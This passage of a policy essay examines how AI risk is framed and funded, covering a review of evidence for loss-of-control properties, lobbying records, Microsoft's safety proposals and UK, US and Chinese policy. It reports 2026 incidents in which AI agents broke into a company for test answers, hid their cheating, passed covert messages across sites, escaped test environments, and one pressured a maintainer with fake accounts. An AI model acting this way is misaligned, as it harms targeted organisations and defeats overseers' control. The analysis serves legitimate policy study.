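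Unions, civil-rights organisations and governments of developing countries would gain influence if officials accepted this view. Critics usually reply that such a long list gives officials no priorities. The Paris and New Delhi summits took up work, energy and access to AI, but their declarations commit governments to very little. The category of structural risk covers some of this group's concerns, and the EU already treats discrimination by high-risk systems as a kind of product fault.

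The division between this group and those who fear loss of control has also become less clear. Sanders wants to ban superintelligent AI. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) criticises people on the left who dismiss such warnings as "criti-hype", exaggerated criticism that helps the companies it targets.

### How good is the evidence for loss of control?

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published their review of one kind of loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a power-seeking system. They drew from earlier arguments a list of eight properties that such a system would probably need, then assessed 19 studies from 2024 and 2025 that had tested AI models for these properties.

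Three authors separately scored every study as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient on whether it really measured the property, whether it covered the whole of it, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. Any "insufficient" score made a study's finding "speculative". Otherwise, findings in favour of the property were called "weakly plausible" if the scores were mostly doubtful and "highly plausible" if they were mostly reasonable. Findings against it were called "weakly implausible" or "highly implausible" on the same basis.

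Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. "Weakly" describes the quality of the evidence, not probability, so the rating does not mean that loss of control is unlikely. No study was rated "highly plausible". The only study with any "highly" rating found that models lacked situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and what situation they are in.

| Property | Rating | Main weakness of the studies | What the incidents of 2026 add |
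|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (pursuing goals alone) | Weakly plausible | Mostly coding and technical tasks | Hundreds of OpenAI agents worked together for days |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Researchers often steered models towards it | Agents hid their cheating from OpenAI |
| Reward hacking (gaming the score) | Weakly plausible | Rare, after artificial training | Agents broke into a company for test answers |
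| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Controlled settings | Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a maintainer, who did not give in |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Staged emergencies | Little |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal) | Weakly plausible | One study, perhaps of erratic behaviour | Unclear |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies that disagree | Little |
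| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Hard to tell knowledge from memorised text | Mythos 5 often took real targets for simulated ones |

The ratings depend a lot on who does the scoring. Uuk and colleagues worked out what stricter and more lenient judges might have concluded. With strict judges, most of the properties drop to speculative, although strategic deception stays weakly plausible. With lenient ones, agency and strategic deception become highly plausible and the verdict on situational awareness reverses. All three scorers list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. That is a reason for some caution, but their verdict is not one a campaigner would want, and they published their scoring rules so that others can repeat the scoring.

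A larger limitation is that the studies covered only models released up to the middle of 2025. None of the studies scored well on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues warn that researchers may never get good evidence of that kind for the most dangerous properties, because a responsible researcher cannot let a model try to escape for real.

In 2026 several companies did something close to that by mistake. Stan reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki for two months, and that six research groups had found the agents passing messages through at least ten other sites. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) mentions escapes from test environments by agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google.

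These events show that such behaviour also appears outside contrived experiments. But they are poor experiments, because OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and nobody ran the same test with unaltered models for comparison. A fair revision of the review would probably raise the ratings for agency, reward hacking and deception, and leave those for replication and self-preservation unchanged.

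Régis and colleagues suggest that governments can act before settling how likely each danger is, by reducing weaknesses in the systems people depend on and limiting how far damage spreads. These measures would help against criminals, faulty software and disobedient AI agents.

### Does talk of loss of control distract from present harm?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, advice that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers. Some critics go further and say the industry created the fear on purpose. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls it a story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

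Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, makes the accusation most carefully. Technology leaders need to tell investors that AI will transform everything, but if that is true, it is hard to see why private companies should be in charge of it. Mulgan thinks they escape this contradiction by offering attractive substitutes for law, such as university ethics centres and research on model safety. The main example is the Bletchley summit and the British institute that came out of it.

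Several claims are mixed together here, and the evidence for them differs.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which stayed higher than concern about extinction in every group. In one experiment, people rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower after reading about extinction, but the result was barely significant statistically and did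 not recur in the next experiment.

So the simple version of the claim fails. But the public can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature can pass two laws at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would make one attempt to deal with AI and then stop paying attention.

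Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy is financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The three senators leading on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

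The same funder had given the think tank RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and had given Georgetown University's CSET $97 million since 2019. The funder also had close links to the companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and the funder's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said the focus on existential danger would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies and distract lawmakers from bias, privacy and misinformation. She also thought licensing, which several of the funded experts favoured, would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

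The people involved answered most of these points:

- Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it did not pursue particular policies, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not choose their offices. Zwetsloot had co-written the 2019 article on structural risk.
- Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most and so help their smaller rivals.
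- Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy.
- RAND said that its funders could not influence its findings, and that analysts could discuss catastrophic and other risks at the same time.

A 2022 Open Philanthropy page weakens the answer about screening. It said the fellowship would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, and that Open Philanthropy valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

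The best evidence of influence concerns RAND. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" expected the following week. The action was presumably Biden's executive order.

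The texts from that period still covered present harms, though. Biden's order also addressed discrimination, privacy and jobs. Blumenthal and Hawley's outline included both licences and lawsuits, and competition between the two does not easily explain why Congress passed neither. Companies were also divided on licensing. Altman asked for it, while the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it.

The claim about motive is the weakest. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that hype and fear grew together because ChatGPT caused both. The worry is also older than the industry. The White House was discussing it in 2016, when OpenAI was a year old.

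Mulgan's charge of substitution is more convincing, particularly in Britain. Three years after Bletchley, the country has a respected testing institute and still no law requiring any developer to use it. But the institute's researchers did not cause that delay, and their November letter to Burnham has increased the pressure to legislate.

### Does the security label help companies avoid product rules?

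The opposite accusation is that companies talk about terrorists and hackers because it distracts lawmakers from the faults in their products. The companies' documents give this some support. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks that 12 AI companies had published after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The frameworks concentrated on predefined dangers such as CBRN weapons and hacking. Most made almost no commitment to look for unknown risks, and measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped".

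One innocent explanation for this emphasis on misuse is that governments had asked about weapons and hacking, and companies know how to filter dangerous requests. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a much more capable model will obey, so companies had no ready solution to include in their plans.

Political spending is a better test, because it shows what companies try to prevent. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reported that super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z were spending heavily to block state AI rules. The leading state laws, in California and New York, are mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of control. Companies trying to steer lawmakers towards security and away from products should welcome these laws. Anthropic endorsed California's, but OpenAI and a16z seem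 to object to binding state rules under any label.

Companies have also used the accident label to avoid duties. In 2023, for example, IBM asked for rules on uses of AI, and France, Germany and Italy echoed the request in Brussels. Such rules fall mainly on whoever sells the hiring program or the medical device, while rules on models fall on the developer. A company that wants fewer duties can therefore be expected to favour whichever label puts them on somebody else.

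### What lobbying records and meeting logs can prove

American companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much as before, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly twice as much, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly their usual amounts. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone.

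These filings show that a company paid lobbyists, which subjects and bills they discussed, and which chambers and agencies they contacted. The filings don't have to include the company's position, the names of the legislators it met or what anyone said. A supporter and an opponent of the AI Kill Switch Act could therefore file identical entries. A filing on the antitrust exemption also wouldn't show whether a company wants it so that AI companies can slow down together or, as Hawley suspects, so that they can write their own rules.

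The reasons for the increased spending are also guesswork. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) links $20 million of lobbying in one quarter to defeats in court, and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links a later rise to the prospect of regulation. Both explanations are plausible, but the filings cannot confirm either.

Much of the money does not appear in lobbying reports. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors before the 2026 midterm elections, many times the lobbying total. Anthropic and OpenAI are both among the donors, so the sum cannot be read as support for one policy. The reports also leave out grants to think tanks and salaries for congressional fellows.

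Meeting logs have similar limits. British ministers and senior European Commission officials publish lists of the outside organisations they meet, usually with a date and a few words about the subject. These lists can prove unequal access, for example if a minister met ten AI companies and no civil-rights group, but not that anyone changed the minister's mind. Similarly, the reviewer list in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names 18 companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and 30 civil-society bodies, but does not show whose comments were accepted.

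Drafts and emails are much better evidence, because they record what somebody asked for. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. A researcher could compare that proposal with the outline that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September. Even a close match would leave some doubt about where the senators got the idea, since Altman had publicly asked senators for a licensing agency in May.

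### Microsoft changes its emphasis

GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* reports that Microsoft's 2023 blueprint for governing AI called for licences for powerful models and "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure. Microsoft's *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* describes the brakes as fail-safe systems for things like the electrical grid, water supply and city traffic. Microsoft mostly described the danger in terms of accidents with machinery.

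Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, talked about control in August 2023, telling an interviewer that people must be able to slow AI down or turn it off (Fortune, 2023). But in an interview reproduced in The Canadian Press' *AI won't pose immediate existential threat but 'safety brakes' needed*, he said he saw no existential threat from AI "over the next decade".

On 8 December 2026 Smith wrote that "AI is slipping beyond our control". Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published the same day, opens with the loss-of-control incidents of the previous six months. It proposes compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also brings back the safety brake, now as an outside control that can pause, isolate or terminate an AI agent. To prevent misuse, Microsoft wants cloud companies and developers to check who is buying large amounts of computing power or access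 to dangerous abilities. The paper's chapter headings do not mention liability, discrimination or bias.

Smith's accompanying post was firmer than the paper, which proposes a "conversation" about putting the most dangerous abilities off limits. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, Smith said private companies should not have AI designed to break encryption, or AI that improves itself without meaningful human oversight and with unlimited computing power. Smith also told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the computing power for the most advanced AI might belong in a national laboratory instead of a company like Microsoft.

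Parts of the plan would suit Microsoft. Government tests would apply first to the companies with the most advanced models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while Microsoft earns much of its money from cloud computing and business software. Microsoft wants every AI agent to have an identity and limited permissions, and it sells tools for managing both. The plan exempts models that anyone can download, and Microsoft offers such models through its cloud. Customer checks would cost Microsoft money, but smaller cloud companies would find them harder to afford.

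Self-interest doesn't explain the change well, however, because Microsoft already sold cloud computing and identity software in 2023. The more obvious difference is the incidents, which gave Smith a public reason to say something that would have sounded eccentric from a company president three years earlier. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, quotes his complaint that the industry has built a system that "no one within it controls", which is closer to structural risk than to any of the three labels.

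AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Smith wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 and said that voluntary disclosure was not enough. If a bill appears, Microsoft's lobbying reports should list it, but the reports will not show whether its lobbyists asked for stricter or looser tests.

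## Whether the label changes what gets funded and required

Lobbying reports show what companies spend on persuading governments, and anyone can compare the labels ministers use with what governments then fund in their budgets. British spending is the easiest to follow because AISI has its own budget line.

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government put £100 million into an expert taskforce on advanced AI models. The taskforce became AISI that November. The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That was 12% of the £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The review also promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit.

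DSIT (2025), the science and technology department that runs AISI, published the yearly funding figures in October 2025. AISI would get £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, "to maintain current operations". The Met Office, the weather service, would get about six times as much over those four years.

The table gives a label only where the stated purpose names or clearly describes a danger.

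| Year | Body | Amount | Stated purpose | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | UK taskforce that became AISI | £100m | Safe development of advanced models | Several |
| 2023 | US National Science Foundation and partners | $10.9m | Research on safe learning systems | Accident |
| 2023 to 2025 | DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5m in prizes | AI that finds and repairs software flaws | Misuse |
| 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | Up to $10m | Setting up the institute | None stated |
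| 2024 | AISI's systemic safety grants | £8.5m | Protecting society from dangers such as deepfakes and cyberattacks | Misuse, among others |
| 2025 | AISI's Challenge Fund | £5m | Preventing misuse, protecting critical systems from failure | Misuse and accident |
| 2025 | AISI's Alignment Project | £15m, partly private | Alignment research | Loss of control |
| 2025 | EU AI Office tender | About €9m | Help with assessing weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control | Misuse and loss of control |
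| 2025 | AISI, for 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240m | Maintaining current operations | Misuse and loss of control |
| 2026 | UK Budget | £500m | Frontier testing, cyber defence, protecting public services | Several |

Some of the money for research on accidents and loss of control came from donors who already worried about those dangers. Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the AI fellows in Congress, shared the cost of the National Science Foundation's programme. Contributors to the Alignment Project included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and a private foundation. The label may have attracted this money, or the donors may have chosen the label along with the project.

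The American rows probably understate spending on misuse, because the National Security Agency runs the government's hacking tests and its budget is secret. Some of the new American work has no dedicated funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump's June order relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for 2027 funds for the clearinghouse it must lead. Trump did, however, tell officials to find grant money for research on detecting software flaws. The administration's 2025 plan for research on interpreting and controlling AI named DARPA to lead the work but didn't say how much would be spent.

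China has no row because the guidance and rules in which its officials discuss AI dangers do not set budgets.

Spending figures are also a poor guide to how seriously a government takes accidents. Product standards and liability cost governments very little, because companies pay for inspections and damages. The European Union has imposed more duties on makers of faulty AI than any other government discussed here, but hardly any of the cost would appear in its budget.

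### What the £500 million bought

The Prime Minister's Office described the Budget's contribution as a single sum of £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, frontier AI testing and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. That description doesn't show how the money is split between misuse and loss of control. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget, gives part of the breakdown, and City AM's *Budget 2026* (2026) adds measures that the chancellor, John Healey, announced on the day.

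| Item | Amount | What it pays for | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | A laboratory to detect biological threats, wider surveillance, medical countermeasures | Mainly misuse |
| AISI | £120m | Tests, research and technical standards | Misuse and loss of control |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | AI tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | Mainly misuse |
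| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents for cyber defence | Mainly misuse |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Detecting and responding to AI systems outside their intended controls | Loss of control |
| Cyber security of public services | £24m | Hospitals, schools and councils | Mainly misuse |

These items add up to £479 million, close enough to suggest that they are most of the same package. However, the prime minister's description doesn't mention biology, and without the biosecurity money the total falls to £314 million. It is also unclear which funding he meant by the £200 million that came "at the last Spending Review". It might be AISI's £240 million rounded down, or the £210 million for the Government Cyber Action Plan, which a minister presented to UK Parliament in January 2026. Adding the £200 million to the first table would risk counting the same money twice.

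On this breakdown, two-thirds of the money goes mainly to defence against attackers and 8% goes to a unit for AI agents that escape control. The remaining quarter goes to AISI and cannot be split between the two dangers, because many of the institute's tests bear on both. Uuk and colleagues note that persuasion and self-copying would help a criminal as well as a system trying to escape its developers. They recommend funding tests for these abilities partly because the tests address both dangers.

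The defensive items overlap in the same way. A water company that repairs a software flaw is safer from both Russian hackers and a runaway AI agent. Better disease surveillance would catch both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

Healey's £120 million raises the £240 million that DSIT had planned for AISI by half, a large gain from a government that was mostly buying cyber and biological defence. The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in model credits (free use of AI models) from OpenAI and Anthropic. That maximum is more than all the public money for biosecurity, although the companies set the price of their own models. The government will therefore depend on two of the companies that AISI tests.

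Two smaller commitments fall outside the security list. HM Treasury promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, which would count as a systemic risk under the International AI Safety Report. City AM reports that ministers will also consult next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches and how to tackle insecure technology at its source. Those are remedies for accidents, but so far ministers have committed only to consulting on them.

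### Telling the label apart from its rivals

Most of the money went to defence against attackers, but the security label may not have caused that spending. The officials who choose a label often choose the safeguard too, sometimes at the same meeting. They may also decide on a policy first and then look for a name that will persuade the finance ministry. Knowing whether the label or the policy came first is useful but not conclusive, because some earlier cause may have produced both.

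Four other explanations compete with the label, and each implies a different pattern.

| Explanation | The pattern it implies |
|---|---|
| The label | Safeguards change after the label does, in the direction it suggests |
| A striking event | Safeguards change within months of the event, whatever officials had called the danger before |
| A change of government | Safeguards change after a new leader takes office and stay much the same in between |
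| Industry pressure | Officials drop or weaken whatever would cost companies most |
| Ease of measurement | Officials fund and require tests that already work, and leave the rest for later |

The best comparisons are cases where some of these things changed and others did not. AISI changed its name but kept most of its work. In the United States, a serious incident occurred while officials were still writing a test, but the order they were working from did not change. Chinese officials adopted the loss-of-control label without a change of leader.

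### AISI under two names

AISI's main safeguards came before the security label. In March 2024, eleven months before the renaming, the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* described the institute's goal as testing the most advanced AI systems. The institute was already looking at both hacking and loss of control.

The new label AISI took in February 2025 does not appear to have pushed loss of control aside. Five months later, AISI opened the Alignment Project, which is devoted entirely to that problem and has three times as much money as the Challenge Fund. The Challenge Fund was also broader than the new name suggested. It offered up to £200,000 per project for work on misuse and on protecting critical systems from failure, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

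The label matches some smaller changes more closely. Startups Magazine's *UK's AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security* describes new partnerships with other parts of government, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. The institute also gained the team on criminal misuse and dropped its work on bias. But ministers announced these changes together with the name, so the dates don't show whether the name led to the partnerships or described them.

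The other explanations don't account for the renaming any better. No AI disaster preceded it. Labour had come to power seven months earlier without changing the name, so the new government in Washington fits the timing better than the British election does. AI companies had reason to like an institute that worked on terrorist threats and not on bias, and on the same day ministers announced a partnership with Anthropic on the use of AI in public services. That shows a shared interest, but not that any company asked for the change. Ease of measurement doesn't explain the choice either, because bias is no harder to measure than deception.

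The break-in at Hugging Face and AISI's own incident, both in July, probably explain the £40 million agent unit much better than the label does. On 12 October a Cabinet Office press release named loss of control as a risk. It warned that a major incident involving AI agents could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, and would need new expertise. Healey announced the unit 16 days later, but budgets take months to prepare, so the press release is unlikely to have produced the money. The July incidents probably led to both the press release and the unit. AISI had studied loss of control since 2023 under both of its names, but the government paid for a unit to respond to it only after AI agents had attacked real organisations.

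Cyber defence was growing before any of this. In April the UK government (2026) promised £90 million over three years to make businesses more resilient, on top of the £210 million plan from January. Ministers seem to have wanted this spending whatever they called the danger from AI.

AISI's spending by research team would be the best evidence for revising this conclusion, but DSIT publishes only one figure for the whole institute. If the share spent on autonomous systems fell sharply after February 2025 and recovered after July 2026, the name would look more important. A Treasury paper proposing the agent unit before July 2026 would weaken the case that the event led to it.

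### The American hacking test

In the United States, Trump's order of 2 June 2026 treated AI danger as a matter of hacking ability six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks the order gave federal agencies. Most are plainly cyber defence, such as protecting military networks and hiring security specialists.

The testing framework that officials finished by 1 August still measured only hacking, although, as Stanciuc noted, AI agents had broken into real companies weeks before. The Congressional Research Service had warned on 9 July that criteria drawn too narrowly could leave gaps, and the public learned of an example a week later.

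Events alone don't seem to explain policy, since the administration responded to Claude Mythos in April with a new kind of test and to the Hugging Face agents in July without one. The UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) said Mythos had found critical flaws that human experts and automated tools had missed for more than two decades. Agencies that already looked for software flaws knew how to respond to that. The July agents raised the question of what a model will do unprompted, which the order did not cover.

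Timing is a simpler explanation. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, 11 days before the framework was due, and officials would have struggled to design a new test in that time. This explanation gets weaker each month the framework stays the same. The administration responded in October, when its Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents, so the July break-in seems to have affected what companies must report more than what the government tests.

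The choice depends partly on what is easy to measure. For hacking, officials can give a model tasks of known difficulty, count how many it completes, and choose the score at which it becomes "covered". Deception is much harder to score because a model may notice that it is being tested, so any pass mark would be easy to dispute.

But other governments went ahead despite this. In a 2024 memorandum, Biden told the US AI Safety Institute to test "system autonomy", and AISI was measuring whether models could copy themselves by 2025. The EU's code required its signatories to assess loss of control before anyone had systematically weighed the quality of the evidence for it. Uuk and colleagues argue that regulators should not hold every danger to the same standard of proof. American officials could have added an experimental test of behaviour without setting a threshold for it.

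The change of president explains why they didn't. A year before the order, the Trump administration had dropped autonomy from the list of risks its own institute should test, and it had wanted less regulation from the start. Industry pressure explains the order's weak legal force, because allies of the technology companies got the review cut to 30 days and kept it voluntary. It explains the focus on hacking less well, because a hacking test is most likely to affect the companies with the strongest models, and Anthropic had already temporarily lost two products to export controls.

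The order's framing seems to have limited what officials tested, but the new administration had chosen that framing, and Mythos gave it a reason to act. The White House's working papers from June to August would show how much the wording mattered. If officials proposed a test of unprompted attacks and lawyers told them the order didn't allow it, then the label itself had a strong effect. If the National Security Agency replied that nobody knew how to score such a test, difficulty of measurement would be the better explanation. If companies objected, industry pressure would explain it better.

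The administration could add a behavioural test to the benchmark in 2027, under the same president and with the order still emphasising hacking. That would suggest that the July incidents had influenced policy slowly, and that the narrow scope was mostly due to deadlines.

### China's guidance and its binding rules

China reversed the American order. It issued binding rules on chatbot content in 2023, a year before its official guidance named loss of control, and it has not since made testing for loss of control mandatory.

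Xi Jinping was in charge throughout, so a change of leader cannot explain why Chinese officials took up the new label or why the binding rules stayed the same.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains the timing of China's content rules. Chinese companies rushed to build their own versions, and the internet regulator published draft rules the following April. The release does not explain why the rules focused on content, since American senators saw the same chatbots and worried about fraud, elections and lost jobs. The Chinese regulator already policed online content, and it extended that work to chatbots.

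Content is also easy to test. Under the 2024 standard for chatbots, a company must ask its model at least 1,000 questions and find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. An inspector can repeat the test and dispute individual answers. There is no comparable test of whether a model would resist being switched off, and the guidance on loss of control mostly recommends engineering measures such as circuit breakers.

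Companies also had some influence. The April 2023 draft required training data and answers to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final measures, issued that July, call for companies to take steps to improve accuracy. The regulator kept the political requirements but relaxed the technical one, probably because the government also wanted a competitive AI industry. Industry pressure may therefore explain how strict the rules were, but the state chose what they covered.

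The strongest evidence that the label had an effect of its own is the guidance for AI agents that Chinese officials issued in May 2026. They issued it two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot have caused it. The safety framework had made preventing loss of control a principle in 2025, and the guidance turned that principle into more practical advice. But the rapid spread of AI agents that spring may also have prompted the guidance, and its effect is hard to separate from the label's.

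The label seems to have changed what Chinese officials recommend, but what they require still depends on the regulator's established work and on how easy text is to check. If inspectors already ask companies about loss of control during registration, before letting a service open, the label affects requirements more than the published rules suggest.

The broader AI law that Chinese officials are now researching will be a clearer test. If it requires testing models for self-copying or evasion of oversight, that would be good evidence that the label led to the requirement, because the law would come at least two years after the guidance and under the same leader. The evidence would be weaker if a Chinese company's agents had attacked somebody in the meantime, since the attack could have prompted the requirement instead.
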